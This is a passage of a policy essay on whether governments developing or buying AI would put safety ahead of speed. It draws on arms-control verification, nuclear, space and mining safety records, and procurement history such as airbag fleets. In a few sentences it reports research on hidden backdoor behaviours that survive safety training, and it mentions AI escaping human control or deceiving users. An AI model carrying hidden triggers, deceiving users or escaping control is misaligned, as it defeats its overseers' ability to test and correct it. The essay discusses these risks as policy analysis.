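If both governments could limit the race, each could be careful with a smaller lead. The day after meeting President Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Neither commitment limits how fast a country may develop AI.

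Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would not have changed much. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state would gain far more by cheating.

His objection depends on how long a breakout would take. If a country needed a year of secret work to gain a decisive advantage and inspectors would notice after three months, its rival would have nine months to respond, so cheating would be unattractive. If two months of secret work were enough, the inspectors would notice too late.

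*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a case in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Both countries gain from restraint, but racing is also a stable outcome because neither wants to be the only one to stop. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety promises help an agreement last.

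In the model, a careful leader can also increase the danger when there is no agreement. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that someone does. This is because the limit slows the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The same could happen if a national project adopted such a limit.

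Verification will be difficult. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware. This might reduce fear of a surprise attack, but it wouldn't slow a race in civilian models that could later serve military purposes.

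AI hardware is easier to monitor than software. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled goods in the nuclear trade have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. He proposes an international agency to inspect AI developers and a chip agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries that reject its safeguards. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about the locations of large data centers and internal AI capabilities.

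An inspector who counts chips doesn't learn whether a model is safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that researchers still have to solve several technical problems before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. A government may therefore be able to make a credible promise to limit computing long before it can make one about how its models behave.

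The leader could also offer the follower something in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides prefer it to a race. An American project would have to give some of its knowledge to China, which would be difficult to defend in Congress.

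A government can make any of these agreements without owning its developers, but it needs enough authority over them to keep its promises. A single national project would put more of the chips in a few places, where inspectors could count them. But if the military ran the project, the government would have more reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

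## Did governments put safety ahead of speed in earlier dangerous technologies?

Military projects have some of the best and some of the worst safety records in modern engineering. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear submarines and plutonium plants with public money. Neither government needed to make a profit, and each feared the other. Their records, along with those of space agencies, power plants and mines, are the closest thing to a test of whether a state that can afford safety measures will choose to take them.

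### Submarines after the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, saltwater short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. In the Navy's account, ice then blocked the air system that should have blown the water out of the ballast tanks.

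Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on the condition that the work didn't delay the vessel. They found 14 percent were substandard, which implied more than 400 weak joints in the whole submarine.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months it created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program's only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and help it recover from flooding. Workers must produce a signed record of the weld, test or material for every part that matters to this purpose. The Navy won't certify a part without this record, even if the part is well made.

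Three separate offices take part in certification. A program manager oversees cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Any of them can stop certification until the others resolve its concern, so a manager can't overrule the engineers to meet a deadline. Many designers and senior managers also go aboard for the sea trials, so they have a personal stake in the quality of the welds.

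Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, had not certified Scorpion, and Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that the program would not have prevented. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine sank in its first 50 years.

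The long comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. Only three of the 16 losses, including Thresher, came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate of one every six years, the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines by the time Sullivan testified.

A separate office, Naval Reactors, oversees the design and operation of the Navy's nuclear reactors. *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003) credits a culture of safety for the office's 55 years of success without a reactor accident. Its director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years, longer than most of the officials who might want a faster schedule. The office has its own representatives in the shipyards, who report to headquarters and can stop work.

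The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents in the same period. In 1961, for example, a cooling pipe broke on the submarine K-19, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. Both navies belonged to a state and had a dangerous rival, so neither fact explains why the American navy's safety record was so much better.

SUBSAFE also shows how a good safety program can weaken. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office, whose audits found discrepancies. A senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. In 2003 Sullivan still worried that mandatory staff cuts would leave too few engineers to check the work.

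### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

The Manhattan Project had plenty of money, but its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, left some of the worst contamination in the country. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. They could make this much safer by waiting before they dissolved it, because fuel fresh from the reactor contains iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. A quarter of the iodine-131 is left after 16 days, and about one part in 2,400 after 90 days.

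In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test, Hanford's operators deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days. The military wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. The experiment, code-named the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 over nearby towns and farms, hundreds of times as much as escaped from the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979. Residents found out in 1986, when the Department of Energy released old records.

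Hanford also stored liquid waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which are thought to have leaked. Because it skipped precautions during the arms race, the government is now paying for a cleanup. In 2022 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining work would cost between $300 billion and $640 billion. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst) describes the department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problems in the nation. *Living in Dose* (Cram 2016) cites a draft White House report from 2000 that found "credible evidence" of a higher risk of illness among nuclear weapons workers.

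The Soviet Union was even less careful at Mayak, the plant in the Urals that made plutonium for its first bomb. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where about 28,000 people lived along the banks. In 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away, but the Soviet government didn't publicly acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

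Both governments were racing a foreign rival and could hide the damage, so the managers of both plants had a strong reason to hurry and little reason to fear the public. A private company would have struggled to keep contamination on that scale secret for decades without the state's help.

### A known fault at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in April 1986 had two dangerous features. The nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam, and an emergency shutdown could briefly increase power in the lower part of the reactor. The control rods used to stop the reaction had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully raised rod entered the reactor, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

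Soviet engineers had seen this happen during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the chief designer told other plants about the problem and promised changes. The changes were never made, and Chernobyl's operating instructions didn't include the precautions he had recommended. The agency's first report on the accident, in 1986, had put most of the blame on the operators.

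About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident, and many more people may have died later of cancer. Soviet engineers then modified the control rods and other parts of the remaining reactors of the same type, which they evidently had the means to do before the accident. INSAG-7 criticized the country's regulatory system as ineffective. The same state designed, built and ran the reactors, and no outside body had enough power to shut them down until the rods were fixed.

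### Deadlines at NASA

NASA, the US space agency, had no shareholders and no direct domestic competitor in human spaceflight. It still lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts after its managers kept the shuttles flying with faults they knew about.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". The officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' warning.

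The Rogers Commission also described the pressure behind the decision. NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights and aimed for 24 a year by 1990, but it flew only nine in 1985. Crews had less time to train, and technicians took parts from one shuttle to repair another. No one invited a safety representative to the discussion of the cold.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, 2003. Foam had fallen off on most earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the damaged wing but never got them.

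The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was trying to finish a major part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. NASA had set the deadline because it needed to show Congress and the White House that it could control the station's costs. The shuttle program had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. The program also funded its own safety staff, which made it harder for them to challenge the program.

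The board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, and recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had already begun to study the Navy's methods. Sullivan reports that 40 Navy specialists spent the week of January 13, 2003, at the Kennedy Space Center. Columbia launched that week, on January 16, and NASA had not yet separated its safety engineers from its schedule the way the Navy had.

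### When one part of government regulates another

A few famous cases can't show whether public bodies are usually more careful than companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities subject to the same American laws: 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for factors such as facility size and type, local income and poverty, earlier violations, state and year.

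| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the air law | Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely |
| High-priority violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely |
| Health violations | Water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations | Water utilities | 29% more |
| Fine after a violation | Power plants and hospitals | 20% less likely |
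| Formal enforcement after a violation | Water utilities | 3% less likely, but not statistically significant |

The differences in air pollution violations are small in absolute terms. About 5 percent of the plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a typical year, so a 20 percent increase is about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large facility, the difference between public and private ones was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how varied the facilities were. Public facilities may also face harder conditions, since they often serve people whom private providers don't want to serve.

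Still, the results count against the idea that a public owner will naturally take more care. Monitoring violations, such as failing to test water on time, are especially relevant because they mostly reflect how a utility is managed, whereas a health violation can result from a polluted river. Testing on time is also a simple way to check that water is safe.

Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. First, a company can usually pass the cost of a safety measure on to its customers if its competitors must pay it too. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices, so the manager may have very little money even if the government has a lot. Second, regulators are less likely to fine a public body for breaking the rules and can seldom threaten to close it.

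Suppose a new filter costs $1 million and the fine for doing without it is $5 million. A company with a 25 percent chance of being fined expects to lose $1.25 million, so it buys the filter. If a public plant's chance is a fifth lower, at 20 percent, it expects to lose $1 million, the same as the price of the filter. Because the manager would have to ask a city council for the money to buy it, breaking the rule is easier. Taxpayers, whom the regulator is trying to protect, would also pay any fine.

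Regulators may be lenient with a public body because they rely on it for an essential service or think of its managers as colleagues. A public body can also ask its political allies for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then obtained an exemption from Congress. In a 1977 essay, *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that people who want stricter regulation may do better to leave daily management in private hands.

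Earnhart and Jacobson are less pessimistic in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. They suggest that public managers may respond more strongly to regulators in some cases because these managers care about more than money. Earnhart and Jacobson also think that some violations at public sewage plants have causes beyond the managers' control. Wilson and Rachal's warning would be most serious for an AI project that a country's defense depended on. Like the Navy, such a project would be hard for a regulator to close.

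A government can reduce the conflict by separating the people who promote a technology from those who regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until Congress split it up in 1974. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) explains that one new agency took over development and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety. Accidents and rapid change then overwhelmed the regulator's staff, and licensing slowed.

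*Uranium Triangle* (2022) tested whether reactors that were scrutinized more closely before they opened were safer afterward. It found that reactors with 1 percent more review time for their operating license had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events, which implies about 24 percent fewer events when review time doubles. The result held up under many statistical checks, but the reactors that regulators reviewed for longer may have differed in other ways too. It is more direct evidence for careful licensing than for the split between the agencies.

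### Nuclear plants after deregulation

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. If competition makes companies careless, these plants should have become more dangerous after they were sold.

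Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. This method removes any trend that affected all reactors equally. Hausman counted fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and measured workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors and may have improved. These reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points.

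Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a safety problem could shut a reactor for weeks. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned $30 per megawatt-hour more than it cost to run, its owner would lose $720,000 each day it was shut. The old owners could recover most of their costs from customers, so they had less reason to prevent shutdowns. Regulated prices gave them something like a soft budget constraint, which doesn't seem to have made their reactors safer.

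It is less certain that safety improved after the sales than that it did not get worse. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither analysis could measure the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare. Most of the old owners were also private companies, so the sales are a test of market competition and provide little evidence about state ownership.

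Hausman warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without the threat of closure, a company could keep earning money from a reactor that needed repairs. She also notes that limited liability gives companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. An AI company that could lose access to the market after a safety failure might behave like the nuclear plants' new owners, but only if regulators could detect the failure.

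### Chinese coal mines

The safety record of coal mining in China seems to favor public ownership. Wang found in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* that during the 1980s and 1990s, the death rate in small township and village mines, many of them private, was almost ten times the rate in state mines. These small mines accounted for roughly three-quarters of the deaths.

The tenfold figure probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups as a whole. In 1995 and 1996, small mines produced around half of China's coal. If they had three-quarters of the deaths, they had about three times as many deaths per ton as state mines. The gap was wider between small mines and the largest state mines, which had the best records. But owners of small mines often hid deaths, so the true gap may have been larger than the official one.

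Ownership also can't explain all of the difference. *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths* notes that large state mines used more machinery and had better management. A ventilation system costs less per ton in a large mine, and many small mines employed farmers with little training. The government was also closing small mines, which gave their owners a reason to make money quickly and avoid spending on safety.

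Changes within the state mines are better evidence, because the owner stayed the same. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, local officials hurried to open new mines. Deaths in state mines rose from around 700 a year in the early and mid-1950s to 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960. Deaths rose faster than coal production did. The state had put a production target ahead of safety, even though no company was competing with it.

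In the early 1980s, by contrast, the government paid directly for safety equipment, spending 1.15 billion yuan from 1981 to 1985. Deaths at the largest state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990. The direct payments ended after 1988, and state mines soon had to compete on price. From 1996 to 2000 they were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year on preventing gas explosions and similar dangers, but spent less than half of that. Safety stopped improving for much of the 1990s. Other things changed at the same time, such as temporary workers replacing experienced miners, but this is some of the best evidence that public funding can make an industry safer and that market pressure can undo those gains.

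Managers of state mines could still be reckless. In November 2004 an explosion killed about 166 miners at Chenjiashan, a large state mine. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Media Summary Coal Mine Disasters in China* (2004) cites a newspaper's allegation that managers had ordered the miners back to work while a fire was still burning.

China's coal mines have since become much safer. Annual deaths fell from 6,458 to 191, according to *Variance Analysis in China’s Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining*, and the death rate has been below 0.1 per million tons since 2018. In 2005 the rate was 2.73, compared with 0.04 in the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*. Experts doubted the official numbers then, but Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*,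 thinks there has almost certainly been real progress. Wright credits economic growth and labor market changes as well as state policy, but thinks state policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement.

American coal companies had reached a far lower death rate decades earlier under private ownership, although much of their coal comes from surface mines, which are safer. In China, many local governments depended on taxes from the mines they were supposed to inspect, and some officials secretly sat on the boards of mining companies. Market pressure seems to have harmed safety in Chinese mines but not in American nuclear plants, most likely because American regulators could close a reactor and had no share in its profits.

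### What the safer programs had in common

The government programs differed most in who could stop the work, why their managers were in a hurry and how much the public knew.

| Program | Who could stop unsafe work | Reason to hurry | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Engineers and auditors outside the program manager's control | Cold War, but one submarine could wait | Thresher's loss was public, and Congress held hearings |
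| Hanford and Mayak | Nobody outside the weapons programs | Race to produce plutonium | Both governments hid the worst releases for decades |
| Chernobyl | A weak regulator | Demand for electricity | Operators' instructions left out a known fault |
| Space shuttle | Managers who were also responsible for the schedule | Flight targets and a space station deadline | The accidents were public, but the earlier warnings mostly stayed inside NASA |

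The power to stop work has the strongest support. Columbia's engineers suspected damage and Thiokol's engineers predicted a failure, but both groups could only advise. Their counterparts in SUBSAFE could have withheld a certificate. For an AI project, the equivalent would be a body that could stop a training run even if the project's director objected.

Publicity matters too, although it didn't prevent a second accident at NASA. The Navy couldn't hide the loss of 129 people, and it had to explain its failures to Congress. In 2004, shortly after mining deaths had started to fall, Chinese officials began to let the press report mining disasters promptly. A secret AI project would face much less of this pressure, because outsiders might not hear about a near miss.

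A foreign rival undermines safety mainly when a government thinks that a delay will let the rival win. The first American nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet one. The US Navy could hold back a submarine for repairs without losing that lead, while the Soviet Union rushed K-19 into service to catch up. This fits the race models, in which a frustrated follower takes the greatest risks. NASA's deadline shows that a state can put itself under the same pressure without a foreign rival.

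These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them famous because they ended very well or very badly. Many other public projects probably had less extreme results. The causes also overlap, since a government in an arms race has more reason to keep secrets and to silence people who want to stop the work. Nobody can tell from these cases how much each cause contributed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

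SUBSAFE works because engineers understand how a submarine floods, so they can list the parts that matter and demand a record for each. Navy inspectors know what a weak pipe joint looks like, for example, and can test for one. Nobody can make such a list for a frontier model. In Canale's experiments, safety training usually failed to remove a hidden behavior when the trigger was unknown. A signed test record would prove that a developer had run the test, but the model could still have a fault that the test didn't cover.

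The Navy also had time to improve its rules. It changed the submarine safety criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, while the submarines stayed in service for decades. An AI safety office might still be writing requirements for one model when the next is ready.

Most of these programs had little commercial competition. The Navy, for example, could keep a submarine in port without losing customers to a private company with a better one. A government AI project would probably have private rivals unless the state merged or restrained them. Even without rivals, officials would have a commercial reason to hurry if they wanted the project to serve businesses and raise tax revenue.

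The biggest difference may be how much a country can rely on learning from accidents. The Navy created SUBSAFE after an accident killed 129 people, and Soviet engineers fixed the control rods after Chernobyl. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, people might have no chance to correct the design afterward. Naval Reactors is a more useful precedent because its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, imposed strict standards before any American naval reactor had a serious accident. But Rickover's engineers could measure radiation and test a cooling pump, and they knew what a reactor accident would look like.

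## Can a government pay for safety through what it buys and funds?

The US Navy could demand a record for every critical weld because nobody else bought nuclear submarines from its shipyards. A civilian agency that buys AI is one customer among many, and it usually wants a product that the developer has already built for businesses. It can still pay more for a safer version, or promise a large order before the supplier invests. It can also refuse to buy anything below a minimum standard, which protects other people if suppliers find it easier to make one product for everybody.

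### How large the premium must be

Suppose a safety measure has a fixed cost of $300 million and adds nothing to the cost of each query. The premium that covers it is the fixed cost divided by the value of the government's business:

| Government business | Premium needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion a year for three years | 300 / 3,000 = 10% |
| The same contract, if the developer must invest first and has a 50% chance of winning it | 600 / 3,000 = 20% |
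| A single contract for $200 million | 300 / 200 = 150% |

The middle row shows that a guaranteed order halves the premium, because a developer that might lose the contract needs twice the reward to take the risk.

A safety measure that costs money on every query is harder for a government to buy for the public. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly sales, including $200 million to the government, and a safeguard costs 2 percent of the sales it covers. The safeguard would cost $4 million a year for the government's version alone and $400 million for all customers, which is twice what the government spends with the company. An agency can therefore protect its own staff cheaply while everyone else is left with the old version, unless private customers want the safeguard too.

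### The standard for government cars

In the early 1960s, American car companies widely believed that buyers would not pay the extra cost of safer designs (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978, *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*). Congress began by setting requirements for the government's own cars. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying a passenger vehicle unless it had the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The law exempted vehicles for combat and field training.

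In June 1965 GSA listed 17 devices that it would require in cars of the 1967 model year, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbags by a former insurance executive who had supported them. One was a steering column that gave way under impact. In older cars the column was a rigid pole that could crush the driver's chest. General Motors had worked on the idea for years and was fitting such columns to all its cars by the time regulators considered a national rule.

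That rule came quickly after Congress passed a general car safety law in 1966. Regulators had little time to write the first standards, so they borrowed from GSA. According to Bunch and Kubacki, 16 of the first 22 national standards for passenger cars drew on GSA's. The steering column requirement applied to all new cars from January 1968. Kahane (1981) found in *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Passenger Car Steering* that it and a companion standard had reduced deaths and serious injuries among drivers in frontal crashes.

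The government's buying power probably deserves little credit for this, because the purchasing rule took effect after President Johnson signed the general law on September 9, 1966. The 1964 law gave manufacturers a year and 90 days after GSA published its list, so the rule began around the end of that September. Manufacturers knew what GSA wanted while preparing their 1967 models, and that may have influenced some designs. But the purchasing standard mainly helped by giving regulators workable requirements to copy.

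GSA also had trouble buying the cars because Congress had capped the price of a sedan at $1,500 ten years earlier and never raised it. Dealers were paying more than $1,900 for comparable models. Walberg (1968) reported in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* that when GSA wanted 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors made an offer. GSA usually received three or four bids. Walberg blamed the safety rules, but by then private buyers' cars also had to meet national standards, and those buyers had no price cap. A government that sets a higher standard and refuses to pay for it may lose its suppliers.

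In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged the General Services Administration to "again undertake" standards for government cars that went beyond the national ones. The Board also wanted regulators to use the government fleet's experience when they raised the standards for everyone.

### Five thousand cars with airbags

The next attempt had funding. In 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the federal road safety agency, canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped, and airbag makers were losing their last contracts. Peck said he still wanted airbags on the road. He and Ford, which had an unused pilot plant, planned for GSA to order 5,000 compact cars with an airbag for the driver.

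Ford supplied the cars, 1985 Tempos, for $7,000 each. The road safety agency paid the extra cost of the airbag, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put at about $1,050 per car. That is 15 percent of the price, or about $5 million for the whole order. When the cars arrived, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said they showed how the government could "use its purchasing power to promote advances in safety" (Dole, 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

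The order gave Ford a reason to build the airbags and gave the government a test fleet. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 126 crashes in which a federal Tempo's airbag inflated, none of which caused a severe or critical injury. One driver died when a head-on collision with a truck destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could work. GAO had warned that the fleet was too small to measure how many lives airbags save, but the fleet could show whether they were reliable and whether drivers accepted them.

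Private buyers were slow to follow. Ford offered the airbag to the public for more than $800, and by February 1987 it had sold only 749 Tempos and Topazes with airbags. In April the government ordered 1,500 more cars, in a $12 million contract reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. In May Ford temporarily cut the price of the option to $295. More than two years after the first delivery, the federal government was still by far the largest buyer of Ford's airbags.

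The market then grew very fast. *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996) reports that manufacturers sold more than a million cars with driver airbags in 1990, and that most new cars had them by 1993. Kahane estimates that the airbags reduced drivers' risk of death by 11 percent.

Accounts of the cause differ. Nader, the consumer advocate, says he persuaded GSA's head to buy the cars, and thinks the order started the competition that eventually changed Chrysler's position. Mannering and Winston (1995) credit consumers, who became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Both explanations are incomplete. In 1984 Dole issued a rule phasing in automatic protection, by airbag or automatic belt, between the 1987 and 1990 model years. In 1987 her department extended a concession that let a car with a driver's airbag comply even if the passenger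 had only an ordinary belt. Ford had promised large numbers of airbags in return. The order for 5,000 cars probably kept the technology alive and produced some of the good news that persuaded buyers, but the rule gave every manufacturer a deadline.

The fleet also failed to reveal the most serious fault, the danger that passenger airbags posed to children, because its cars had none. By July 1996, investigators had identified 22 children who may have been killed by passenger airbags in minor crashes. Ford's engineers had worried about children on the passenger side before the government placed its order. A buyer's test fleet gives evidence only about the products and people in it, so an AI model that works well for civil servants may still be dangerous when a skilled hacker uses it.

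### Promising to buy what doesn't exist yet

GSA ordered airbags that Ford already knew how to make. For a product that still needs a large investment, a buyer can use an advance market commitment, a binding promise to pay a set price for a product that meets agreed criteria. This commitment solves the hold-up problem, which *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyzes. Once a company has paid for its research and factory, a powerful buyer can offer a price that barely covers the cost of production. A company that expects this won't invest unless the buyer commits to a better price beforehand.

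Donors tried this with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They committed $1.5 billion to help buy the vaccines for low-income countries. Manufacturers could charge up to $3.50 per dose, and they received a subsidy of another $3.50 per dose on the first 21 percent of each contract. Gavi, the alliance that buys the vaccines, reports that three manufacturers agreed to supply more than 1.65 billion doses through 2029. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports more than 150 million children immunized and an estimated 700,000 lives saved.

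The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors paid too much. The people who designed the commitment knew little about what the vaccines cost to make, and MSF thinks a lower price might still have attracted manufacturers. Pfizer and GSK then lowered their prices by only about 15 percent in a decade. An AI agency would also have difficulty setting a price, because developers know far better than any official what a safety measure costs them.

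A government's commitment to buy a safety product would also need criteria for what the product must do. The World Health Organization could specify these for a pneumococcal vaccine, and similar vaccines were already in use in rich countries. A government could write such a commitment for a narrow AI product, such as a classifier that blocks 99 percent of a secret set of dangerous requests while refusing fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. It couldn't yet write one for a model that will never deceive its users, because nobody knows how to test for that. Kremer and colleagues found that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far the product has developed, which suggests that governments should fund research directly until such a test exists.

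### What civilian agencies ask for now

Under its present rules, the US government pays for very little safety. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires agencies to adopt it faster and remove bureaucratic barriers. It also requires testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. M-25-22, on purchasing, emphasizes competition, American products, protection of government data and the ability to switch suppliers.

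A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Suppliers must also provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model and its limits. These documents could help an agency judge a model's safety, but none of the three memoranda requires a developer to show that its model can't help build a weapon or escape human control.

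GSA, which once ordered cars with airbags, has focused on getting AI almost free. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google offered its AI for 47 cents per agency, and Elon Musk's xAI soon offered its own for 42 cents. If 400 agencies had accepted OpenAI's offer, the company would have received $400, and a 150 percent premium would have added $600.

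The companies presumably hoped to win users who would pay full price later. Such offers save taxpayers money but leave the government with little bargaining power. Lockwood warns that an AI company short of staff and computing power has no good reason to divert them to a government that expects a discount, much as the carmakers ignored GSA's $1,500 sedans.

In March 2026 GSA proposed standard contract terms for AI that would require suppliers to report security incidents and would restrict the use of government data for training. The terms would also let agencies use a model for any lawful purpose and prevent it from refusing requests because of the developer's policies. Those policies contain many of the developer's safeguards, so this part of the proposal would require suppliers to be less cautious. These two terms resemble those at the center of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

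European buyers ask for more evidence, though mostly in the form of documents. The European Commission supports optional model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 tells public bodies to choose the "most advantageous" bid, which needn't be the cheapest, so they may pay more for safety. Central government departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. These records help outsiders find problems, but usually after the government has bought the tool.

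### A small customer

Government customers appear to provide a small share of the leading developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have provided 1.4 percent of that revenue. The true government share may be higher because agencies also buy models through cloud companies and contractors. Still, a developer could probably lose all its civilian government customers without serious financial harm.

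Federal agencies bought only a small share of America's cars too, and GSA's standards still spread to other cars. But a carmaker that designs a safer steering column saves money by using it in every car. A software company can easily maintain a separate version for the government. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud services for the US government to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic has built models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. A government's standard is therefore most likely to reach the public when it changes how a developer trains its main model, because a second training run would be very expensive, while a filter added after training is easy to leave out of the public version.

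### What Apertus gave up

Governments also pay for models directly. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. Because they had no product to sell, Apertus is a useful test of what a public developer will give up.

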